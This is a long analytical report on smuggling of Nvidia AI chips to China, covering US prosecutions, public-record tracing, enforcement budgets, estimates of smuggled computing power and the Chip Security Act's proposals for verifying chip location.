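The policy change makes it harder to argue that these chips were a grave danger. Ganjei told reporters that they served military AI rather than "AI like ChatGPT", which is misleading because developers train chatbots on the same chips. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, was more careful when he spoke to The Wire China. He doubts that such schemes could supply the clusters of 100,000 or more chips that frontier developers want, but thinks the chips may reach research institutes or military users who run simulations on smaller machines. Nvidia replies that China has more than enough domestic chips for its military.

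### Florida, Thailand and Los Angeles

The Florida case involved a Tampa company called Janford Realtor, which had never completed a property deal. In November 2025 prosecutors charged four people with using it to buy Nvidia chips for China. *Tech company CTO and others indicted*, a repost of the news, quotes the Justice Department's account of four planned exports. According to that account, two delivered 400 A100s between October 2024 and January 2025, and agents disrupted the other two, which involved ten supercomputers containing H100s and 50 separate H200s.

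In the case of Tommy Shad English, Matthew Kelly and Stanley Yi Zheng, no chips seem to have moved. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an October 2023 order for 750 servers, worth about $170 million, in the name of a Thai company. English certified that the servers were not going to China and paid more than $20 million up front. He then asked the seller to copy Zheng and Kelly on emails about the compliance review. The seller noticed that Zheng's company was in China and that nobody from the Thai company was on the thread. The chipmaker could not verify the Thai user, and the sale fell through. Two months later, English allegedly tried the same seller again on behalf of a second Thai company.

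CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* quotes Nvidia as saying the outcome showed its due diligence "works well". It did work here, but the alleged conspirators made the scheme easy to detect by including the Chinese participant on the email thread. CRN also links the servers to Super Micro. If that link is correct, Super Micro's compliance staff caught a deception by outsiders while, according to prosecutors, senior colleagues were successfully deceiving them.

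The largest of the smaller cases came in October 2026, when the FBI and other agencies arrested Greg Lui, owner of Earthmade Computer, near Los Angeles. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced a three-count indictment over servers sent to China through third countries with false paperwork. Dennis's *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (2026) describes a route from Los Angeles through Kuala Lumpur to China, with $176 million in wire payments. An FBI official alleged that Lui sold to the Chinese government, which would make the case more serious than an ordinary resale.

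| Case | Amount | Countries crossed | How it came to light | From shipment to charge | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper, Houston | At least $160 million exported or attempted | Singapore, Malaysia; allegedly Canada | Border stop, then information from a logistics company | About 6 months to Hsu's arrest; a year for Gong and Yuan | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty |
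| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100s delivered; $3.89 million in payments from China | Malaysia, Thailand | Unclear; agents stopped later shipments | 10 to 13 months | Four people charged |
| English, Kelly and Zheng | About $170 million sought | Thailand (planned) | Seller and chipmaker questioned the order | Nothing shipped; 29 months after the order | Three people charged |
| Earthmade, Los Angeles | Over $300 million | Malaysia, Singapore | Unclear | Unclear | Lui charged |

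Dennis adds the Super Micro case to all of these except the Thai one and gets about $974 million of diverted hardware. That total combines servers that allegedly reached China, failed attempts and, in the Florida case, wire payments, so it doesn't measure how much hardware got through. It also depends heavily on allegations. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in the five cases, some of whom have pleaded guilty, and notes that one judge has excluded key evidence.

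American agents mostly see what passes through America. Heim found Gatekeeper striking because the smugglers worked inside the United States, where law enforcement is much more active than in Malaysia or Singapore, and he asked how many similar schemes exist. The paperwork for Lui's shipments appeared valid when they left, EconoTimes reports, because neither Malaysia nor Singapore required a licence at the time. An inspector who opened the boxes would have found exactly what a lawful shipment contains. (BIS announced in November 2026 that it would require licences for both countries and three others.)

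### Traces in public records

Investigators outside government can find some diverted chips without informants. C4ADS, the group that examined Megaspeed's ownership, used purchase notices from Chinese public institutions, which sometimes name the chip model, and trade data from Southeast Asia, which list the description, value and destination of individual shipments. If a restricted model appears in either source and its maker had no licence to send it to China, it has probably been diverted.

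In procurement notices from July 2025 to January 2026, C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. Companies without credentials supplied the chips as part of much larger contracts. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. The defence ties matter more, because government ties mean little for a Chinese university. A BIS rule meant to keep chips from weapons researchers is failing if those researchers can order them by public tender.

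The trade data showed 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, going through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments averaged $268,000, roughly the price of one eight-chip server. That suggests a steady trade in single machines, well below the scale of the criminal cases.

Both counts are minimums, because C4ADS could include only chips that the records named. Private companies, which buy most of China's AI hardware, publish no tenders. A search for Nvidia products would also have missed every Gatekeeper shipment declared as "adapters". The counts could also include chips they shouldn't, since a university may buy old stock that entered China before the controls, and a published award does not prove delivery. But 56 chips in six months is so few that a few mistakes would hardly change the conclusion. Even that many could be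 enough for a laboratory that needs to run an existing model or a modest simulation.

### What BIS has to work with

BIS had about $122 million in 2025 to enforce controls on AI chips and every other controlled product, from machine tools to night-vision equipment. Prosecutors say servers worth four times that amount reached China in three weeks of the Super Micro scheme. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has compared the bureau's enforcement budget with the value of a single shipment of high-end chips, according to CyberScoop, and says the bureau suffers from "chronic underresourcing".

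Congress raised the bureau's whole budget, which includes licensing and rule-writing, from $191 million in fiscal 2025 to $235 million in fiscal 2026. At the average price of Megaspeed's imports, the extra $44 million would buy about 1,300 Nvidia chips. Staff may be a tighter limit than money, because experienced investigators take years to replace and The Wire China reports a steady loss of employees since the start of 2025. It also reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, the removal of two officials who worked on China's technology.

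BIS is most thinly staffed where the chips change hands. In early 2025 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. It made more than a thousand end-use checks a year in 2022 and 2023, but those covered all controlled goods worldwide. In the United States it can get help from other agencies, as it did in Gatekeeper, where agents from the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations worked alongside its own. In Malaysia it depends on the local police agreeing to help.

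Conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act already carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and smuggling carries up to 10 years, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hao Global could also have to pay twice what it gained from the offence.

### Does smuggling pay?

Suppose a smuggler buys chips with his own money and sells them in China at a mark-up *u*, a fraction of the purchase price. With probability *p* the authorities catch the shipment, confiscate it and impose a fine of *f* times the price. Each dollar spent on chips earns *u* if they get through and costs 1 + *f* if they don't, so smuggling pays on average if

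(1 − *p*)*u* > *p*(1 + *f*)

which rearranges to

*p* < *u* / (1 + *u* + *f*)

The table gives the chance of detection at which the profit disappears, for three invented mark-ups.

| Mark-up in China | Confiscation only | Confiscation plus a fine of twice the price |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 20 percent | 8 percent |
| 50 percent | 33 percent | 14 percent |
| 100 percent | 50 percent | 25 percent |

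With a 50 percent mark-up, the authorities would have to catch one shipment in three to make smuggling unprofitable if they only confiscated the chips, but one in seven if they also collected the full fine. A shell company has nothing to pay a fine with, so in practice the most its owner stands to lose financially is the chips. Hsu risked little of his own money, because his customers in China had sent money in advance. If the buyer bears the loss of the goods, prison is almost the only thing left to deter the middleman.

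Prison can go into the same kind of sum. Say a middleman earns $3 million from a deal and would regard a likely sentence as equivalent to losing $20 million. If the chance of being caught is 5 percent, the deal is worth $1.85 million to him on average:

0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 20 = 1.85

Doubling the sentence would reduce the expected value to $0.85 million, if he saw the loss as twice as large. Doubling the chance of detection would reduce it to $0.7 million. He would still go ahead in either case. The expected value would turn negative, at minus $1.3 million, only if both doubled. The numbers are invented, but they show why a higher maximum sentence on its own may achieve little. People also tend to discount punishments that are distant or unlikely, which is a reason to spend on detection first. Neither measure does much about organisers who stay in China.

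Nobody knows the value of *p*, because it depends on how many shipments get through unnoticed. Gatekeeper suggests that it varies a lot over a network's life. Hsu's first shipment went through without trouble, months before the Atlanta stop. If each shipment has a 5 percent chance of discovery, a network has about an even chance of completing 14 shipments undetected. Detecting a network early therefore matters much more than winning a conviction after the chips have gone.

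That is an argument for paying informants. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that the informant in this case came forward "out of the goodness of their heart", and he supports a bill that would reward people who report violations. The reward could be a share of the penalty, but a share of a fine on an empty shell company is worth little. A share of the seized hardware would be a better incentive. The government seized more than $50 million in chips and cash in Gatekeeper, and a tenth of that would be $5 million, more than the middleman earns in the example above.

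### The cost to lawful trade

Companies that sell AI hardware worry that stricter enforcement will mostly burden honest customers. In *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), the law firm Arnold & Porter advises sellers to identify the end user of AI chips even when the buyer is an American company, and to consider asking for certificates. A seller may have to check hundreds of ordinary customers to find one smuggler like Hao Global. The certificates may also do little to stop smuggling, since English signed one and Hsu lied to Lenovo's compliance team.

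The burden matters more for small orders. If a thorough check of a buyer's finances and premises cost $50,000, it would add about half a percent to Hsu's $10.8 million purchase, which is hard to call excessive. The same check would add almost a fifth to the price of one of the $268,000 shipments that C4ADS found, and a small university or start-up might reasonably object. Exempting orders below a certain size would spare such buyers, but it would also give smugglers a reason to split their orders, as some presumably do already.

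Heim told The Wire China that catching every smuggler would not be cost-effective, though he thinks the government should ask sellers for more due diligence. These cases suggest that the most cost-effective checks are simple questions about large orders: who is paying, whether the company has any business, and whether anyone at the supposed end user will answer the phone. Calling the end user helped to stop the $170 million order, and asking who was paying would probably have exposed Hao Global. Hiring more BIS staff puts no burden on lawful trade, so the industry's objection applies much more to new duties on sellers than to a larger enforcement budget.

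### Enforcement in transit countries

Singapore has no general duty to enforce American export rules, so its police look for breaches of Singaporean law. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about who would use the servers. The offence in such a case is lying to the supplier, regardless of what happens to the chips afterwards. Megaspeed's former chief executive received only a warning, which showed the limits of this approach.

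Malaysia went further in July 2025 and began requiring a permit, with 30 days' notice, for the export, transshipment or transit of American AI chips. This gives Malaysian officials legal grounds they previously lacked to stop a shipment. But an exporter who declares chips as adapters will not apply for a permit, so enforcing the rule still requires inspectors to open boxes. Heavy-handed checks could also drive some of Malaysia's data-centre business elsewhere.

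Taiwan has brought a larger case than either. According to EconoTimes, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung indicted nine people in August 2026, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300, a newer Blackwell chip, had entered China. At eight chips per server, that would be nearly 600 chips, each far more powerful than those in Gatekeeper. Local prosecutors can question warehouse staff and seize company records without waiting for an American request, which makes them a useful substitute for the officers BIS lacks in the region.

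## Counting the smuggled chips

Adding up intercepted shipments gives a very low figure for smuggling. In October 2026 Malaysia reported stopping servers worth $12.2 million that had been declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The 50 shipments that C4ADS traced over three years were worth about the same. Prosecutors say the Super Micro scheme moved about forty times as much in three weeks. Researchers therefore estimate the total from the smuggling that has come to light and a judgement about how much has not.

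The most detailed attempt is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch counted only chips that physically entered China, not chips rented abroad. It made two estimates, one from chips that allegedly left lawful supply chains and one from the market where Chinese dealers sell them. Since nearly every smuggled chip passes through both stages, the two totals should roughly agree.

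### Starting from known diversions

Epoch listed the public allegations from 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. The list comes to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Super Micro accounts for 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed for 111,000, so these two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the H100e total. Hao Global, the main company in Operation Gatekeeper, adds fewer than 2,000.

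The list could overstate smuggling because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. Epoch assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers did. For Megaspeed, it assumes between zero and 50,000 chips. The upper limit is the difference between the 136,000 chips the company imported and the 86,000 or so that Nvidia catalogued. Epoch then applies a general discount, treating reports as about 80 percent accurate.

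The list could also be far too low, because it leaves out every scheme that nobody noticed. Epoch assumes that investigators and journalists have found between 10 and 80 percent of diverted computing power, with a median of 25 percent. (A footnote puts the top of the range at 60 percent.)

The middle values give a rough version of the calculation. Three-quarters of the Super Micro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all the smaller cases add up to about 190,000 H100e. Applying the discount and dividing by the detection rate gives

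190,000 × 0.8 / 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Epoch's full model, which lets every input vary, gives a median of about 530,000 and an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the detection rate. In the rough calculation, changing only that rate gives estimates from 190,000 at 80 percent detection to 1.5 million at 10 percent. Changing only the accuracy of reports, across Epoch's whole range of 61 to 94 percent, gives estimates only between about 460,000 and 710,000.

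The detection rate is also the input with the least evidence behind it. Epoch based it partly on the detection rates for tax evasion (about 25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). Tax authorities can check their rate through random audits, but nobody does this for data centres. Epoch has a good reason for choosing a higher rate than for some other contraband, because catching a repeat smuggler also exposes earlier shipments.

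A single detection rate for schemes of every size is harder to accept. A rate of 25 percent implies three undetected chips for every known one. Since two huge schemes account for most of the known chips, applying that rate means assuming that several more of similar size went undetected. A company that buys billions of dollars' worth of servers without an obvious use for them is probably easier to notice than a dealer who moves a few dozen chips a month. If so, the true total is lower than this method's estimate.

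On the other hand, the lawful trade is large enough to hide such a scheme. Malaysia imported $5.33 billion worth of GPUs between February and April 2025, according to TrendForce (2025), equal to about an eighth of Nvidia's projected revenue for the quarter. One alleged operation would involve more chips than all those on Epoch's list combined. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, helped arrange shipments that took about 240,000 banned chips into China. The claim comes from two people who know her, and it is unclear how far those shipments overlap with Megaspeed's purchases.

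### Starting from the sellers

China does not prohibit reselling chips that are under US export controls, so dealers there advertise openly and sometimes talk to reporters. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to have the chips. Epoch assumes from such reports that there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025. It assumes that each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year.

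The ranges are so wide that it makes sense to use their geometric midpoints, about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller. Multiplying them gives nearly 120,000 chips for 2024. Epoch also assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips go through sellers and that end users arrange the rest themselves, which raises the total to about 144,000.

A few very large dealers can change this result. According to the Financial Times, one called Gate of the Era sold almost $400 million of hardware during the months in 2025 when Washington blocked H20 sales. Epoch therefore allows for sellers moving up to 40,000 chips a year in that period, as many as 25 typical dealers combined. Including such large sellers gives the estimate a long upper tail, with a median of about 700,000 H100e through 2025 and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

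Dealers have reasons to exaggerate their stock, and if one sells to another, both may report the same server. Epoch's wide ranges may allow for these problems, but the model doesn't correct for either specifically.

### Combining the two

Epoch combined the estimates with a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each uncertain input from its assumed range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The median is the middle result, and 90 percent of results fall inside the interval. Epoch averaged the simulated totals from the two methods, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because indictments contain specific quantities.

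The combined median of 660,000 is nevertheless closer to the seller-based median of 700,000 than to the diversion-based median of 530,000, because both methods sometimes produce extremely high totals, which raise the median when the two are averaged. Averaging also narrows the range. The combined interval starts at 290,000, higher than the interval from either method alone, because the two methods seldom both produce very low results.

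That narrowing is justified only to the extent that the two methods' errors are independent, and the methods overlap somewhat. Five small cases appear on both of Epoch's lists, and the Financial Times often found dealers selling Super Micro machines, some of which may be the ones in the indictment. The published interval is therefore probably too narrow.

### How much of China's supply this is

Epoch's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100e from lawful imports and domestic factories at the end of 2025. Smuggled chips would make up 19, 35 or 57 percent of all computing power in the country under the low, middle and high estimates, respectively. Smuggling could therefore be anything between a useful supplement and China's main source of computing power.

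Calculating severity also requires figures for rented chips and for *D*, the computing power that Chinese users would have bought without the controls. The table uses 1 million H100e for rented chips, close to an estimate discussed below. Purely for illustration, it sets *D* at 5 million H100e, a quarter of what the leading chip designers have sold worldwide.

| Smuggled chips | Share of computing power inside China | Severity if *D* is 5 million |
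|---|---|---|
| None | 0 percent | 0.56 |
| 290,000 H100e | 19 percent | 0.50 |
| 660,000 H100e | 35 percent | 0.43 |
| 1.6 million H100e | 57 percent | 0.24 |

On these assumptions, smuggling at the middle estimate lowers severity from 0.56 on paper to 0.43 in practice. At the high estimate, it removes more than half of the controls' effect. Which row is right depends mostly on the detection rate, but the guess about *D* affects severity even more. At the middle estimate, severity would be about 0.29 if *D* were 4 million and 0.64 if it were 8 million.

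### Whether Epoch counted some chips twice

Epoch counted Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate cases. It noted that Megaspeed seemed to be a different company from Company-1, the buyer in the Super Micro indictment, and that reports named Nvidia and the server maker Aivres as Megaspeed's suppliers. However, the December 2026 indictment links Megaspeed to two of the men charged in the Super Micro case.

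This does not by itself mean that Epoch counted any chip twice, which would require the same chip to be among both Company-1's purchases and Megaspeed's recorded imports. Some of the newly alleged orders may be in neither group. According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), prosecutors say that Yih-Shyan Liaw asked a broker to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed. At eight chips each, 1,000 servers would hold 8,000 chips, or 20,000 H100e if all were B200s. If the servers went straight from Japan to China, they are missing from Epoch's list. It is also unclear whether they were delivered.

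The error is largest if every missing Megaspeed chip was also a Company-1 chip. The Megaspeed entry should then be removed, which lowers the rough total from 610,000 to about 435,000. That would cut the diversion estimate by nearly 30 percent. The combined figure would fall by less, because the estimate from sellers does not depend on Megaspeed. An error of this size would matter, but much less than the eightfold range in the detection rate.

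The chips may not be missing, which is a stronger reason to doubt the Megaspeed entry. Grunewald reports that Nvidia has since said it visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Jensen Huang says the company "counted every one". But Nvidia has not published how many it found in those warehouses. It also told officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, two of which said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. So Epoch's range of zero to 50,000 still seems right.

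### Other estimates

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. Its simulation covers two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and send them on. In the other, genuine cloud companies act as fronts, placing large orders with manufacturers and re-exporting part of what they receive.

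CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces for direct evidence and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' reported stock implied around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS rightly calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, since several dealers can advertise the same machines. Still, the listings make it hard to believe that the trade was negligible.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, extends the estimate to 2025 and puts the total at 452,000 H100e, with an interval from about 194,000 to 1.3 million. News of the Super Micro charges alone raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000, so the estimate will probably change again when prosecutors bring the next case.

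| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | About 17,000 to 780,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.3 million H100e |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e |

The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI took many of its assumptions about Chinese sellers from CNAS too. If CNAS misjudged the number of dealers or the size of their orders, all three estimates would be wrong.

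The estimates differ most over which chips were smuggled. ChinaTalk treated all 140,000 chips from 2024 as equal to H100s, while Epoch converts CNAS's figure to 103,000 H100 equivalents because CNAS assumed that about a third were older A100s. For 2025, Epoch assumes an even split between Blackwells and older models. A B200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so on Epoch's figures, smuggled computing power tripled between 2024 and 2025 while the number of chips rose by about two-thirds.

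The chip research firm SemiAnalysis has published a much higher figure. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server's power, that would be about a million chips. They would equal 1 million H100e if all were H100s and perhaps 2 million or more if most were Blackwells.

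SemiAnalysis compares the number of GPUs leaving factories with the number that data centres outside China report having installed. This method doesn't require guessing detection rates, but it counts every chip in storage, in transit or in an unreported data centre as possibly smuggled. It also relies partly on private data that outsiders cannot check. SemiAnalysis published its figure in December 2026, so it can include most of a year that Epoch's leaves out. The figure is still a reason to take the upper half of Epoch's range seriously.

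### What customs records show

Trade statistics provide a check on smuggling estimates that doesn't rely on indictments or dealers. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz's analysis for Epoch, compares the two countries' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China. Smuggling could produce such a gap, because smugglers have much more reason to lie to Malaysian officials than to Chinese ones.

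At Megaspeed's average import price of about $34,000 per chip, the missing $3.2 billion would buy around 94,000 chips. If half were Blackwells, the total would be roughly 165,000 H100e, a quarter of Epoch's median, which is plausible for one route among several.

There are innocent explanations for the gap too. Nanos and colleagues point out that China records where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they send them. A server assembled in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong could therefore count as an import from Malaysia in China's data and as an export to Hong Kong in Malaysia's. Ordinary servers, which need no licence, share a customs code with AI servers. Some of the gap could even be lawful AI hardware, since China bought almost $18 billion of H20s before April 2025, and servers containing them could have taken the same route.

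SemiAnalysis's most striking figure is that China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports to China. This ratio is weak evidence of smuggling because of the same difference in bookkeeping. Taiwan makes many of the world's servers and ships them to other countries first.

Prices are better evidence. Nanos and colleagues calculate that the servers in the Indonesian and Malaysian trade cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server, and that the average jumped in 2026. The servers were very probably AI machines. But a high price does not show whether a machine had a licence, and some Nvidia chips again entered China lawfully in 2026. Customs records can support little more than Juniewicz's claim that the data are "consistent with" smuggling.

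### China's computing power by source

ChinaTalk offers the most complete published breakdown of where China's computing power comes from. Unlike Epoch's shares, it includes chips rented abroad.

| Source | H100e | 90 percent interval | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36 percent |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32 percent |
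| Lawful foreign chips in China | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16 percent |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16 percent |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100 percent |

By this count, China has smuggled in about as much foreign computing power as it has bought lawfully. The figure for lawful purchases is the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Chinese manufacturers also publish sales figures, but it is less certain that their chips perform as advertised. The total includes every chip ever acquired, even those that have since broken down.

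ChinaTalk had a colleague make a separate estimate of the total, based on the computing power that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and he also got about 2.8 million. A reader pointed to another possible check, a Chinese government speech that gave the country's AI computing power as 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). If that figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, fairly close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China. If it refers to 8-bit operations, it equals half as many H100e.

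Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS study, gave the newest estimate in November 2026, writing that smuggled and remotely used chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The share is 52 percent by ChinaTalk's figures, a difference well within the error of either estimate. If smuggled and remotely used chips are both at the low ends of ChinaTalk's intervals, and the other two sources are at their medians, the share is 37 percent. With both at the high ends, it is 70 percent.

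Renting is probably the larger of the two and may soon be much larger. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access at about 1 million H100e in 2026 and projects 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If that projection held, China would rent as much computing power abroad as ChinaTalk now counts from all four sources.

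## The Chip Security Act: checking where a chip is

Estimates of smuggling vary so widely because nobody knows where most exported chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require exporters to be able to check. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced it in May 2025. As of 8 December 2026, the annual defence bill included chip-tracking requirements but had not yet passed Congress.

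### The bill's progress

The original *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip. An amendment published in August 2025 allowed a year (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

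Supporters then tried to attach it to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, Senate leaders planned to add it along with two other bills, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say over chip exports, and the MATCH Act would push allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment.

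The scandal over Jensen Huang and Megaspeed helped all three. Criticism of Huang from both parties persuaded lawmakers to back the package, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, gave it on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China in*). Five days later a senior House Republican released the negotiated defence bill, which included new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that week.

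The details below come from the version Huizenga offered in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Negotiators may have changed some of them since.

### What exporters would have to do

Under the June text, Commerce would have a year from enactment to issue a final rule. Any controlled data-centre chip, or server containing one, would then need a "chip security mechanism" before a company could export it, re-export it or transfer it within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify whether the product has illegally gone to China or another country of concern.

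Commerce could check a chip's location without a mechanism inside the chip. It could accept periodic audits at the buyer's site, or regular statements from an American company that keeps continuous control of the chips. It could also require location checks over the internet, or any other method that it thinks gives "significant confidence". The requirements may differ by region and company. An American cloud company running its own data centre in Malaysia might only have to certify that its chips are there, while a new local firm might have to accept both audits and location checks.

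The duties would apply mainly to companies that design and export chips, such as Nvidia and Super Micro. Foundries would be exempt unless they also design the chips. Commerce could keep a register of the location and current user of every exported chip, and could demand the information it needs for this from anyone who sells, distributes or guards one. The final rule could also require companies to tell BIS when a check fails or someone tampers with a chip.

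This leaves much to Commerce. If it accepted scheduled audits alone, the law would add little to the kind of inspection that dummy servers allegedly defeated in the Super Micro case. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) makes a similar criticism of the March version, arguing that inspections have to be random or at very short notice. The March version required verification "to the maximum extent practicable", but the June text requires it only as far as it is consistent with Commerce's own recommendations to Congress, so Commerce could require little verification if its recommendations were modest. Commerce could also waive the requirements if it found, among other things, that they put too great a burden on American competitiveness.

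The June text also does not direct Commerce to apply the rules to chips sold inside the United States. Hao Global, the shell company in Operation Gatekeeper, bought its chips as a domestic customer, so its supplier would have had no new duty. A smuggler who declares chips as "adapters" is also unlikely to register them for tracking. Nvidia could close much of this gap by putting location software on every chip it sells, but the bill would not require it to.

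### Location by signal delay

The most promising of the permitted methods uses the speed of light. The chip holds a secret digital key, and the verifier has a matching public key that can check the chip's signature but cannot forge it. A check has four steps:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
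3. The server checks the signature. A valid one shows that the reply came from the holder of that key, and that the holder signed it after receiving the number, which nobody could have predicted.
4. The server measures the time between sending the number and receiving the reply.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres per second. If the round trip takes time *t*, the chip's distance *d* from the server cannot be more than

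*d* ≤ 300,000 × *t* / 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels there and back. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 300,000 × 0.005 / 2 = 750 kilometres of it, so the chip cannot be in China. Hainan, the large island off China's southern coast, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

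The true distance is usually much shorter than the limit. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, and *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) calculates that each kilometre of cable adds about 10 microseconds to the round trip. A 5-millisecond reply has therefore travelled through at most 500 kilometres of cable each way. The true distance is shorter still because cables take detours and the chip needs time to sign. But the 750-kilometre limit is safer to enforce because it holds for any route, including radio links. Servers in several cities can narrow the area further, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

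A slow reply does not prove that a chip is far away. A delay of 20 milliseconds could mean that the chip is 3,000 kilometres away, perhaps in southern China, or that it is in the next building on a congested network. Because network problems can only add time, the server can repeat the test and use the fastest reply. One fast reply is enough to show that the chip was nearby at that moment. If every reply is slow, the delay needs explaining, but the chip may still be nearby. A power cut or a strict firewall could also stop a chip from replying at all, even if it is where it should be.

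Any automatic alarm therefore has to tolerate some failures. In the system that Rajaraman and colleagues propose, a legitimate chip fails about one check in a thousand, so checking a million such chips every hour would produce about a thousand false failures an hour. They would flag a chip only when it has failed at least nine of its last thousand checks. If failures are independent, about one legitimate chip in a million would fail that many. With hourly checks, a chip that stopped responding would be flagged within nine hours. Failures are not always independent, because one broken cable can cut off thousands of chips, but investigators could recognise such a fault fairly easily.

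The method also works less well near China. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to respond to a server in the city within one millisecond to rule out a location in China. That leaves little time for ordinary network delays.

### What location does not show

A fast reply doesn't show who is using a chip or what for. A Chinese company can rent an Nvidia chip in Malaysia that passes every location check, so buyers who could no longer get smuggled chips might rent instead.

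The reply also shows where the key is, but this reveals the chip's location only if the key cannot be extracted from the chip. Location checks therefore depend on how well the chip protects its key, and they would need independent security testing before BIS relied on them.

Chips without power cannot respond to a location check, and many of the disputed chips were in boxes. The checks could not have distinguished a Megaspeed chip in a Malaysian warehouse from one on its way to China. Commerce could set a date by which each chip must be installed and responding to checks.

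Such a deadline would mainly help investigators act sooner. If the servers in the Super Micro case had been subject to regular checks, thousands of them would have missed their deadline or stopped responding, and investigators could have asked to see them within days, months before the company's own audit.

### How the alternatives compare

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, assess ten methods that could be in place in about a year. They rate on-site inspections, random return requests and signal delay as highly effective. Of these three, only inspections are already in use, but they are expensive and intrusive, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for risky exports and cases where a cheaper check has found something odd. They doubt that BIS would have enough resources even with the $450 million the Trump administration has requested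 for it in fiscal 2027, nearly double the agency's current budget.

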